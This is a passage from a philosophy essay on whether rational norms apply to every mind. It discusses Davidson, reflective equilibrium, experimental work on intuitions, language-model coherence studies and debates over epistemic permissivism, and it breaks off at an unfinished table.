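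Very strange minds could fall between Omar and that being, and Davidson's argument doesn't determine where the boundary lies. A mind could be right about the tables and birds around it while disagreeing with every human about infinity, the distant future, how much evidence to demand, or what is worth wanting. Charity gives these minds some common ground, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth or Omar is right about the next raven.

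### Belief and the aim of truth

Another constitutive argument starts from the nature of belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing with imagining. A woman who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers summarise this as "belief aims at truth".

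If a belief is by nature supposed to be true, then anything that has beliefs is subject to a standard it did not choose. Its false beliefs are faulty, and two contradictory beliefs can't both meet the standard. Stephen Stich thought people could stop valuing truth for its own sake. On this view, he would be recommending that they replace belief with something else.

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raised a difficulty for similar arguments about action, in which some philosophers had tried to derive requirements on action from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch imagined someone who says he is content to be a "shmagent", a being that does things much like actions but lacks whatever feature is supposed to make someone an agent. This person asks why he should be an agent instead.

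The same question arises for belief. Suppose a being has "shmeliefs", which store information, guide its behaviour and usually change with what it sees, but whose purpose is to keep it calm. If Ruth tells the being that one of its shmeliefs is false, it can reply that shmeliefs aren't supposed to be true. It can also ask why it should have beliefs instead, and Ruth can't answer that by repeating the definition of belief.

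Defenders of constitutive views reply that a being that asks whether it should have beliefs wants the correct answer, so it already aims at truth on at least one question. Enoch answered such replies by arguing that being unable to stop an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may have no reason to try for checkmate. The reply also doesn't apply to a being that never asks whether it should have beliefs.

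Enoch's objection seems right that definitions alone can't give a being a reason to care about truth. But the being would find it hard to manage with shmeliefs alone. To stay calm, it must find out what calms it, and a comforting but false answer would leave it agitated. So it needs some states that it corrects when they are false. This reason to care about truth is practical and depends on the being's goals, so it can still have shmeliefs about anything that doesn't affect those goals.

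### Does any argument compel every mind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any argument there is a possible mind that would not accept it. Suppose that when a certain mind accepts an argument, one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which that transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment instead. This is physically possible however good the argument is, so whether an argument compels a mind to agree depends on how that mind works. Yudkowsky also applied the point to priors. Two Bayesians with different priors can follow the same rule for learning from evidence and still, like Ruth and Omar, make opposite predictions.

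Yudkowsky's claim that every argument has some mind that rejects it is mostly compatible with Frege and Davidson, though it seems to contradict them. It doesn't follow that some mind rejects every argument, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. Davidson has to deny only that a mind could reject everything. A machine with one grey man in it has a blind spot, and Davidson's principle of charity allows for blind spots. If grey men reversed every signal of assent in the machine, an interpreter would do better to conclude that −3 volts meant "yes". Yudkowsky himself says that stripping a mind of all its assumptions would leave a rock.

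The two sides differ over how far one can generalise about minds. Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, and says that a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This is a good reason to doubt his main target, the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the true morality and follow it. But it does not count against claims that follow from what a mind is, just as the number of possible triangles does not count against the claim that none has four sides.

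Defenders of constitutive views can abuse this reply by refusing to call a system a mind unless it accepts their favourite argument. Frege and Davidson give independent reasons for the definition of a mind to require a little logic and a core of ordinary true beliefs, but those reasons don't justify requiring Ruth's prior, let alone a morality. Excluding a system from the definition also doesn't make it harmless. A machine that failed every test for having beliefs might still beat people at chess or mismanage a power station.

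### Do rational norms apply to language models?

A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues asked which of the two a language model resembles. They granted that a model's internal states can represent the world and asked whether any of those states are beliefs.

For a model that has only learned to predict text, they answer no. The purpose of its states is to give the right probabilities for the next word, and a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose if it helped the model predict its training text. Such states look much like shmeliefs. The text also contains contradictions, so a model that learned it faithfully might well end up incoherent without failing at its task.

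Developers usually train such a model further, for example by adjusting it towards answers that people rate highly. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's states can acquire truth as part of their purpose and become beliefs. Developers might achieve the same effect by connecting the model to the world through a camera, or by training it on text they chose for its truth. Coherence requirements would then apply to the model as they do to humans.

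Applying them to degrees of belief requires a way to measure a model's credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose this formula:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here p is a claim, and the model receives the question "Is it the case that p?" The term as(p) is the total probability the model gives to answers such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) is the total for answers such as "no". If a model gives 0.6 to the first group, 0.2 to the second, and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If the same method gave a credence of 0.45 in the denial of p, the two credences would add up to 1.20. The model would then be incoherent in the same way as the man who was 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain, and if it aims at truth, the argument about accuracy would count against it too.

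The formula captures only what a model's answers reveal, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Hofweber and colleagues also concluded in 2024 that requirements on changing one's mind, such as Bayes' rule, did not yet apply to language models, because they couldn't say what a model's evidence was and because retraining changes a model from outside. Systems that search the web or run code during a task and revise their answers based on the results have something closer to evidence.

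There are reasons to doubt the distinction Hofweber and colleagues draw between the two kinds of model. They acknowledge that people who rate answers can reward only what the raters believe to be true. Also, if the process that shaped a state determines its purpose, then human beliefs, which natural selection shaped for survival and reproduction, should aim at having descendants. Perhaps human beliefs aim at truth because accurate beliefs helped people's ancestors survive. But an accurate picture of the world also helps a model predict text, and Hofweber and colleagues say this usefulness isn't enough to make a state a belief, so they would need to explain why it was enough for humans.

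### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human ratings can't respond to norms at all. On this account, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as fixed, whatever it would gain by crossing them, and must stop when it is about to cross one. Training on ratings instead combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. A system that maximised this score would give up 100 points of accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction.

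Sarma adds that the signal to stop must interrupt reasoning from outside, much as pain makes a person pull her hand off a hot stove. More calculation can't supply this signal, because a system whose reasoning has gone wrong can't rely on that reasoning to detect the fault, and a second system that checked the first would need a third to check it. On this view, a system without such a signal is only an instrument, however sophisticated its output.

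One difficulty comes from Sarma's own reply to the objection that humans are optimisers too. Sarma argues that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but the mechanisms it produced don't work by calculating reproductive success. The same could be true of a language model. The score shapes the model during training, but the finished model need not compare the scores that possible answers would earn when it answers a question. Whether it has boundaries it won't trade depends on what training produced, and the training method alone doesn't settle that.

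The argument also excludes too much. The ideal agent of expected utility theory puts every outcome on one scale, so by Sarma's test it could not respond to norms, yet many universalists regard it as the model of rationality. Some critics of expected utility would welcome that result. But responding to evidence seems to consist mostly of weighing it. When Ruth sees the ravens, she should become more confident that the next will be black, and she needs no alarm to do so. A critic can accept Sarma's claim that anyone who denies that norms have any basis relies on norms in doing so, and still doubt that following a norm requires an alarm.

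### Alien content

Davidson assumed that an interpreter could state a being's beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever question this for artificial systems in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Applied Philosophy of Language*. Alien content is content that humans don't or can't express. For example, a program that plays the board game Go might have an internal state that responds to a type of position no human player has a concept for.

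Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and mental states their content. In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever drew on metasemantic theories on which content depends partly on things outside the mind, such as a word's causal history. They proposed removing whatever was specific to humans from these theories, then applying them to AI. If such a theory is correct, the Go program's state could have a definite content because of how it arose and what it responds to, even if nobody could translate it. The fifth step of Davidson's argument would then be false for human interpreters.

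Davidson argued in 1974 that this kind of possibility makes little sense, because any evidence that people couldn't translate a form of activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. His argument is persuasive for total failures of translation. The Go program is a less extreme case, since people understand the game, can see which moves the state leads to, and can translate many of the program's other states. They might even discover that two untranslated states should never occur together, and so detect a kind of incoherence in the program when they do. But they could not judge whether the program's evidence supported either state without knowing what that state was about.

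## Whether intuitions can define rationality when reasoners differ

The arguments of Frege and Davidson leave room for minds that people could understand but that find different inferences reasonable. Philosophers usually test a theory of rationality against intuitions about cases, so such minds would test their theories against different intuitions. If intuitions are only evidence about the standard of rationality, a community with unusual intuitions has unreliable evidence. But if intuitions determine the standard, as the habits of English speakers determine English grammar, the community has its own standard.

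### Goodman's virtuous circle

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the classic account of how intuitions could justify rules of reasoning. Goodman was responding to a puzzle from David Hume, who asked what justifies people's expectation that bread will continue to nourish them. It has nourished them in the past, but they can suppose without contradiction that it will poison them tomorrow.

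Stich and Nisbett (1980) explain in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* that Goodman began with deduction. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows a valid rule, and they justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the particular deductions they make and accept. They change a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he called the circle virtuous and said that agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed. He thought the same was true of predictions. On his view, people are right to expect bread to nourish them because the expectation follows rules that fit their considered practice.

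John Rawls later adapted the procedure to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, distinguishes two claims Goodman might have been making. The first is that passing the test is good evidence that a rule is justified, and the second is that being justified consists in passing the test. Stich thinks Goodman meant the second, and only the second would allow intuitions to define rationality.

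### One procedure, two results

Suppose Ruth and Omar both follow Goodman's procedure. Each considers three cases, predicts what will come next, and notes how firmly the prediction seems right:

| Case | Ruth at first | Ruth afterwards | Omar at first | Omar afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred black ravens | Black (firm) | Black | Another colour (firm) | Another colour |
| Thirty green frogs from one pond | Green (firm) | Green | Another colour (firm) | Another colour |
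| Ten heads from an unfamiliar coin | Tails (weak) | Heads | Heads (weak) | Tails |

Ruth looks for a simple rule and finds that "Expect long runs to continue" fits her judgements about the ravens and the frogs. It conflicts with her judgement about the coin, which she holds only weakly, so she gives that up and expects heads. Omar finds that "Expect long runs to break" fits his firm judgements, and he gives up his weak one. Each now has a rule that agrees with all their judgements, and neither has misapplied the procedure. Reflection has not brought them closer together, because they still disagree about the coin, and each now holds the other's original opinion.

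Some philosophers would ask for wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules must also fit her other views, such as those about knowledge, meaning and how the world works. This might help if Omar accepted something that counted against his rule. But he might instead believe that nature tends towards balance, and then his rule would fit his wider views very well. Stich suspects that including people's philosophical convictions would help strange rules survive, because many people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views.

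Even one person could reach different results. Goodman didn't say what to do when someone can give up neither a rule nor an inference that conflicts with it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) remark in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that there had been almost no attempts to make the method formally precise despite its popularity, and they propose a formal model. A precise procedure would remove some of the ambiguity, but it would still need judgements to start from.

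### The gambler's fallacy

Many gamblers follow a rule like Omar's. Someone who has thrown a fair die twenty times without a six may think that a six is now more likely, although the chance is still one in six. The mistake is tempting because the chance of twenty-one throws without a six is only about 2.17 per cent. But the chance of twenty throws without a six is only about 2.61 per cent, and those throws have already happened. The chance that the next throw will also not be a six is therefore 2.17 / 2.61, or five in six.

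Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that the gambler's fallacy passes Goodman's test for many people. They reason by it, and would probably accept it if someone put it into words. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in a logic textbook whose revised edition appeared in 1874. He told readers that the longer a face of a die failed to appear, the closer its appearance came to certainty.

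Other errors are just as natural. If both parents are taller than about 95 per cent of people of their sex, most people expect the children to be about as tall for their sex. On average the children will be shorter than that, because the link between the heights of parents and children is imperfect. In another kind of experiment, people look at figures like these and decide whether a treatment works:

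| | Cured | Not cured | Share cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

The untreated patients recovered just as often as the treated ones, but many people overlook this and conclude that the treatment works because so many treated patients recovered.

Stich and Nisbett acknowledged that some of their evidence was anecdotal and that the experiments gave little evidence about which rules people would accept on reflection. A defender of Goodman could add that people give up these rules once someone explains the error. Stich and Nisbett had seen this happen when they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy how past throws could affect future ones without causing them. The believers were often stumped and became open to the correct view.

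But Stich and Nisbett had also made a few people doubt the correct view. They argued that a fair coin must land heads and tails about equally often in the long run, so extra tails must make up for a run of heads. In fact, later tosses only dilute the run. If ten heads are followed by a thousand more tosses, about 500 of those will be heads, making the total about 510 heads out of 1,010, or 50.5 per cent. The people who heard the bad argument didn't see this, and Stich and Nisbett stopped for moral reasons before converting them. A defender of Goodman could count only the results of good arguments, but would then need a standard for good arguments that did not come from the procedure.

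He could also accept that the fallacy is justified for gamblers who hold to it after reflection. Stich and Nisbett found this bizarre and thought almost everyone would agree. A relativist could answer that people who find it bizarre are judging by their own way of reasoning. But then nobody could tell the gambler he was reasoning badly, except by standards he has considered and rejected.

### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

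In the 1970s, psychologists reported so many errors of this kind that some concluded people were systematically irrational. L. Jonathan Cohen replied that no experiment could show this, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, which appeared in 1981 and later as a book chapter. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence for a theory of good reasoning consists of people's untutored judgements about particular inferences.
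2. The theory should capture most of these judgements as simply as possible, and it can ignore scattered exceptions.
3. A psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason would idealise from the same judgements in the same way.
4. The two theories will therefore match.
5. So normal people have an underlying ability that meets the norms, and their mistakes are lapses in using it.

Cohen modeled his view on Noam Chomsky's account of language. English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences because they are tired or distracted, but these slips could never show that their knowledge of English is defective, because that knowledge determines what counts as English.

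A well-known experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird tests how far lapses can explain people's errors in reasoning. They showed people four cards, each with one half covered. The visible halves showed a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. People had to say which covers to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the first and last cards, because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right could break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. Most of the others chose the first and third cards, or the first alone.

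People do much better when the rule is familiar. When the experimenters used envelopes and asked whether every sealed one had a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. Cohen could say that those people plainly had the ability and that the abstract version kept others from using it. But inattention doesn't seem to explain why some people who had chosen only the first card kept to their answer even after seeing the last card uncovered and agreeing that it broke the rule.

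Stich and Nisbett's argument was about Goodman and came out a year before Cohen's, though writers often treat it as an answer to Cohen. Stich answers Cohen directly in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985). He mainly objects that Cohen assumes everyone has the same underlying ability to reason. People might differ in this ability, just as French and Korean speakers know different grammars. If they do, Cohen's method will produce several theories of good reasoning. This is a problem because people want to know which way of reasoning is correct, whereas linguists don't ask which language is correct.

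Cohen could say that each person's reasoning ability is right for that person, but then a stupid inference would be fine if it came from a stupid ability. Or he could treat the majority's ability as the standard. Stich doubts that most people share any one ability, and thinks that if most people ignore a statistical principle, then most people reason badly. This second objection assumes that statisticians can be right when most people disagree with them, which Cohen's argument puts in question. Still, Cohen's argument supports a single human standard only if human reasoning abilities are uniform. It gives even less support to a single standard for humans and artificial minds, since applying his method to a community of Omars would show that their reasoning was faultless too.

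### Could evolution vouch for human intuitions?

Some philosophers have hoped that natural selection guarantees human rationality. They argue that animals with true beliefs outcompete animals with false ones, so evolution must have favoured reliable ways of reasoning, which are the rational ones. If they were right, human intuitions about reasoning would deserve trust, but a mind that did not evolve would have no such guarantee of rationality.

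Stich rejects both steps. In experiments by John Garcia and colleagues, rats ate or drank something with a distinctive taste and then received enough radiation to make them ill. After one episode they avoided that taste, even if the radiation came hours after the meal. If they had eaten two things, they mostly avoided the more novel one rather than the more recent one. In the wild, a rat that learned this way might usually be wrong about what had made it ill. But a rat loses little by avoiding harmless food, while eating poison twice can kill it, so natural selection could favour a rule that usually leads to false conclusions.

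A rule that is usually right can also fail in new surroundings. One species of toad learns after a single attempt not to eat a noxious millipede, but it will keep swallowing pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Stich thinks people do something similar when they expect great events to have great causes, or a remedy to resemble the illness. These expectations may have worked well enough for hunter-gatherers, but they are a poor guide to the causes of cancer.

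These examples show that selection doesn't guarantee good reasoning in every setting, but not that human intuitions are generally unreliable. Selection gives the least reason to trust intuitions about questions that didn't affect survival, which include most of the unfamiliar cases that philosophers judge by intuition.

### Appeals to experts

Stich and Nisbett at first suggested that a rule is justified if it fits the considered practice of experts. The gambler's rule fails this test because statisticians reject it. But someone can say, "The experts reject this rule, and they are wrong." That may be foolish, but it isn't a contradiction, as it would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". Stich and Nisbett therefore proposed that a speaker who calls a rule justified means that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate.

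On that account, a dispute about whose judgement to follow may have no rational solution. Stich and Nisbett compared such disputes to political ones, in which power, personal style and historical accident affect the outcome. If people and machines disagreed in this way, each side could cite its own experts. By 1988 Stich had given up the appeal to experts too, because experts might come to accept absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs. Defining experts as people who reason well would avoid this problem but require a separate account of what it is to reason well.

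Stich's later objection applies to any theory that tries to choose between ways of reasoning by analysing the word "justified". Suppose people discovered a culture that reasoned quite differently, and each group's reasoning matched its own standards for evaluating beliefs. Knowing this wouldn't help anyone decide how to reason, because people may have inherited their standards from their culture, just as they inherited their habits of reasoning. Eklund's problem of rival concepts has the same structure.

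One reply is that evaluation has to stop somewhere, and that people who ask whether they should be rational have not understood the word. Stich agrees that it has to stop, but he thinks people can first assess their standards by the other things they value, as he later argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason*. Paul Thagard similarly proposed asking which norms best achieve the goals of a practice, because reflective equilibrium could settle on norms that are stable but inferior.

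A universalist can accept most of these objections. They count against the claim that reflective equilibrium makes a rule justified, but she needs to claim only that it provides some evidence that the rule is justified. As with any evidence, she would want to check it against something else and would trust it less where other careful reasoners got different results.

### Do people's intuitions differ?

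Stich later helped test whether such differences exist among people. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stich published surveys of students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007), a seminar handout, explains that they grouped the students as having Western, East Asian or South Asian backgrounds. The best-known question was about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob thinks Jill drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick or that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Philosophers call this a Gettier case because Bob has good reasons for his belief, but it is true only by luck.

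Most philosophers say that Bob doesn't know that Jill drives an American car, and 49 of the 66 Western students agreed. But 13 of the 23 East Asian students and 14 of the 23 South Asian students said that he does know. In another story, a rock hits Charles and changes his brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right, though he is unaware of this. Western and East Asian students both tended to deny that Charles knows the temperature, but East Asian students did so more often. The difference disappeared when the story said that the elders of his community had arranged the change.

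Later work has not supported the most striking result. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study. Kim and Yuan reported in 2015 that they found no evidence of a cultural difference in judgments about Bob and the car. Edouard Machery, Stich and others also put Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found that people in all four countries tended to deny knowledge.

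Philosophers still disagree about how much intuitions vary across groups of people. Joshua Knobe has argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups. Machery and Stich reply that his conclusion rests on a selective sample of studies and that the literature as a whole shows significant variation. Daily Nous presents the debate in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*.

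These surveys are mostly about when to use the word "know", and people could disagree about that while drawing the same conclusions from the same evidence. In 2002, Ara Norenzayan and colleagues published work closer to the question of rationality. They gave European American, Asian American, Chinese and Korean students tasks in which following a formal rule led to one answer and relying on experience or resemblance led to another. European Americans were more willing to set intuition aside and follow the rule. When the two did not conflict, the groups reasoned similarly. This looks more like a difference in how people weigh shared considerations than a difference in basic principles, which is also how MacFarlane saw the disagreement between Galileo and Bellarmine.

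Even if all humans agreed perfectly, their intuitions would not be the standard for every mind. People share a species and much of their upbringing, so they could all have the same blind spot. Stich also points out that if being justified consisted in reaching reflective equilibrium, someone who settled on the gambler's fallacy would be justified in using it. That is a problem for the account even if no such person exists.

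### What language models can show

AI systems might seem to provide the missing comparison. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between outcomes from a long list, two at a time, then checked whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a utility function described their choices more accurately. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's.

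The design gives some reason for caution about a conclusion a universalist might draw, that minds become coherent as they become more able. The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so a model could not answer that it preferred neither, as the woman with the egg and the album might. The researchers also combined the answers from both orders of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would look indifferent when it might have had no view at all. And a model's choices on a questionnaire may differ from its choices during a task.

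In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven language models problems psychologists had used to study human biases. The models made mistakes, but often not the ones people make, and they gave different answers when asked the same question again. Models do, however, share many errors with each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three wrong options and each model picked one at random, they would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

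Developers train language models on large amounts of human writing, much of it the same from one company to the next. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note in their survey that systems can absorb human biases from the human data they learn from. So if several models agree with people about what is reasonable, the agreement may come from the text they have in common. Models are therefore weak evidence about what minds with separate origins would think. Disagreement between models and people is somewhat more informative, because it arises despite the shared text.

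Programs that learn without human examples are better evidence. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. Despite this separate starting point, it partly converged with human players, rediscovering many of their standard sequences of moves while coming to prefer some that people hadn't used. But the program and human players were learning to meet the same test, because the rules of Go define winning, and no such rules define how much evidence a mind should require before it believes something.

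### Strange intelligence

An earlier version of the program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It played several moves that experts thought bizarre but that helped it win, and in the game it lost, it made mistakes that experts would avoid. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) uses the match to illustrate his student Kendra Chilson's argument that people should stop placing AI systems on a scale from subhuman to superhuman. She expected AI systems to remain "strange intelligences", which combine serious weaknesses with superhuman skills.

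Schwitzgebel argues that the world is too complicated for any limited mind to represent fully, so every mind uses simplifications and shortcuts, and there is rarely a single best set. A system built very differently from a human will use different shortcuts, which will succeed and fail in different situations. A driverless car may misjudge the movement of a bus in a way no human would. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, people see two equal lines as unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and that mistake might look just as stupid to a machine.

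Stich's work suggests why people find the machine's mistakes more damning. He argued that when people attribute beliefs to someone, they assume that the person resembles them in relevant ways. They can easily imagine making a mistake about cards or dice, so they treat it as an error in reasoning, but a mistake they can't imagine making leads them to doubt that there was any reasoning at all. If so, people's intuitions about unfamiliar minds are biased.

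Schwitzgebel's example of a common-sense failure came from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and newer systems may not repeat it, but his argument doesn't depend on any one failure. He predicts that minds built differently will have different strengths and weaknesses, which fits the finding that models often make mistakes where people do not. The best models also share errors, which suggests that AI systems may be strange in similar ways.

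He also hopes that strange AI philosophers will produce ideas that no human would have. His own experiment illustrates how hard it may be to get ideas independent of human ones. He and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings and asked it philosophical questions. Experts often couldn't tell its answers from Dennett's. The imitation was impressive, but it is little evidence of what a mind that had never read any human philosophy would conclude.

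### One intelligence or many?

Researchers disagree about whether minds this different are comparable. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions. Intelligence realists think all intelligent systems have a single capacity to some degree, which scientists could discover and use to rank them. Intelligence pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of body and environment, with no common scale. Many researchers fall in between. Someone could, for example, believe in a universal capacity but test systems separately on each kind of task because nobody yet knows how to measure that capacity.

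When larger language models improved on many kinds of task, realists saw progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists saw systems getting better at the tests people had chosen. Pluralists quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

Pluralists take their best examples from animals. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well where there are no landmarks but would work badly in a forest, where remembering landmarks is better. Realists answer that both methods solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the ant has no such problem, and that observers impose this description on it.

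Realists often use a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ × V_μ(π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V_μ(π) is how well the agent does in that environment, w_μ is the weight that environment receives, and Σ means adding up over all the environments. Some invented scores show how much the weights matter:

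| Agent | Score in desert | Score in forest | Total if desert weighs 0.7 and forest 0.3 | Total if desert weighs 0.3 and forest 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks distance and direction | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Remembers landmarks | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Does both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.915 |

The tracker scores higher than the landmark user with one set of weights and lower with the other. Pluralists are right that the scores alone don't determine which of the two is more intelligent. But the agent that does both scores highest whatever the weights, so some comparisons between different minds do make sense. Oldenburg and colleagues note another problem with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

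A pluralist about intelligence could still be a universalist about rationality. She might think that ants, octopuses and language models have abilities that nobody can rank, and also that, for any reasoner, seeing a hundred black ravens is evidence that the next one will be black. But Legg and Hutter's formula shares a difficulty with bounded optimality. Anyone who wants to use the formula against Omar has to defend a particular choice of weights, which is much like defending a prior.

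## Whether starting beliefs can be right or wrong

Ruth and Omar drew opposite conclusions from a hundred black ravens because they started with different priors, so anyone who calls Omar irrational has to find fault with his prior. Roger White's 2005 paper *Epistemic Permissiveness* began the current debate about whether a prior can be at fault. White defends uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a claim. Permissivists such as Thomas Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield think it sometimes supports several.

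### One rational answer, or several?

Permissivists often begin with examples such as palaeontologists who have read the same papers but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It is hard to believe that everyone on the wrong side is irrational. A defender of uniqueness could answer that two people rarely share all their evidence, since anything in their lives might bear on the question. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that this treats too much as evidence. If the layout of grocery stores in Ohio were relevant to the dinosaurs' extinction, nobody could say that a palaeontologist had more relevant evidence than a philosopher who had visited more of the stores.

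Smith's survey of the debate, *Permissivism* (2023), reports another doubt, raised by Nathan Ballantyne. Writers usually describe the people in these examples as thoughtful and competent, so readers may be judging only that the people are rational. A rational person can still hold an irrational opinion on a particular question.

A better argument against uniqueness is that it requires implausible precision. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that someone must have seen before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black, and there is one correct credence in the claim that a flock of crows is within a kilometre of here. General principles, such as preferring the best explanation, don't yield such numbers. Rudolf Carnap looked for principles that would, and Schoenfield thinks his project failed. A defender of uniqueness can say that vague evidence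 calls for a range of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6, but then the ends of the range must be exact.

This argument gives Omar little support, because it suggests that credences of 0.95 and 0.96 might both be rational, while his is 0.048. Most permissivists can say that his credence is outside the permitted range, but they then have to explain what sets the limits of that range. According to *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, permissivists have not explained why some cases are permissive or how permissive they are.

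### White's pills

White's best-known argument is about arbitrariness. Suppose a woman has no evidence about some claim and randomly takes one of two pills, one that causes belief in the claim and one that causes disbelief. If she remembers how she got her belief, she will see that it is no more likely to be true than its opposite, so she should give it up. White thinks a permissivist is in the same position. If the permissivist's evidence makes belief and disbelief equally rational, she seems to have no more reason for her opinion than the woman who took the pill.

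Schoenfield answers that what a person should believe depends partly on her epistemic standards, or how she weighs evidence (for a Bayesian, her prior). Having standards involves expecting them to lead to the truth. A person can therefore accept that rival standards are rational while expecting them to serve her worse, and she would refuse a pill that might give them to her. She can't defend her own standards without relying on them, but defenders of uniqueness have the same problem.

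The reply has an odd consequence, a point Smith attributes to David Christensen. The woman must think that someone with the same evidence has responded to it rationally but is less likely to be right than she is. She seems to be claiming a way of reaching the truth other than responding rationally to evidence. It is also hard to see how she could ever doubt a standard that always comes out best when judged by itself.

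Titelbaum and Kopec defend permissivism without assuming that people favour their own standards. They imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but reason by different methods. On every question nine of them agree and are right, and nobody can predict who will be the exception. Each person is right 90 per cent of the time, so it seems rational for each to trust her own method, even the one who is wrong. But if two of them compare answers and disagree, neither has any reason to think she is the one who got it right this time, and Smith concludes both should suspend judgement. Permissivism is therefore easier to defend when it is applied to people who don't know that someone else has rationally reached a different answer.

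Ginger Schultheis raises a related problem in *Belief and Evidence* (2018). Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.4 to 0.8, but a woman isn't sure exactly where the range ends. If she adopts 0.8, she risks being irrational, and she could avoid that risk by moving to 0.7. So 0.8 looks like a bad choice even though it is permitted. In *Uniqueness and Modesty* (2021), Bradley thinks permissivists can block the argument, and says the issue depends on whether people should be certain that their credences are rational.

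### Do different goals permit different credences?

Kelly has suggested a source of permissiveness other than priors. William James observed that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these goals conflict. Given the same evidence, someone who cares more about believing truths might have a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win an election, while someone who cares more about avoiding errors might have a credence of 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable, given their goals.

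Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, compares this with ordering food. One person should order fries and another ice cream because they like different things, and if they swapped tastes, they should swap orders. Credences don't work this way under the usual measures of accuracy, because anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score best. The measures differ in how heavily they penalise large errors, but updating by Bayes' rule maximises expected accuracy on all of them. If the two voters swapped goals, their credences should stay at 0.7 and 0.6, so the difference must come from their priors.

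Kelly's suggestion would work with a measure such as plain distance from the truth. But by that measure, a woman who is 70 per cent confident of rain does better to become certain, and Horowitz thinks this drawback is too serious to accept.

### When evidence brings people together

Differences between priors would matter less if evidence always removed them. Suppose two people watch someone toss a bent coin. Statisticians call their priors Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50). Someone with a Beta(a, b) prior predicts as if she had already seen a heads and b tails, so her credence that the next toss will be heads is (a + heads seen) / (a + b + tosses seen):

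| Evidence | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
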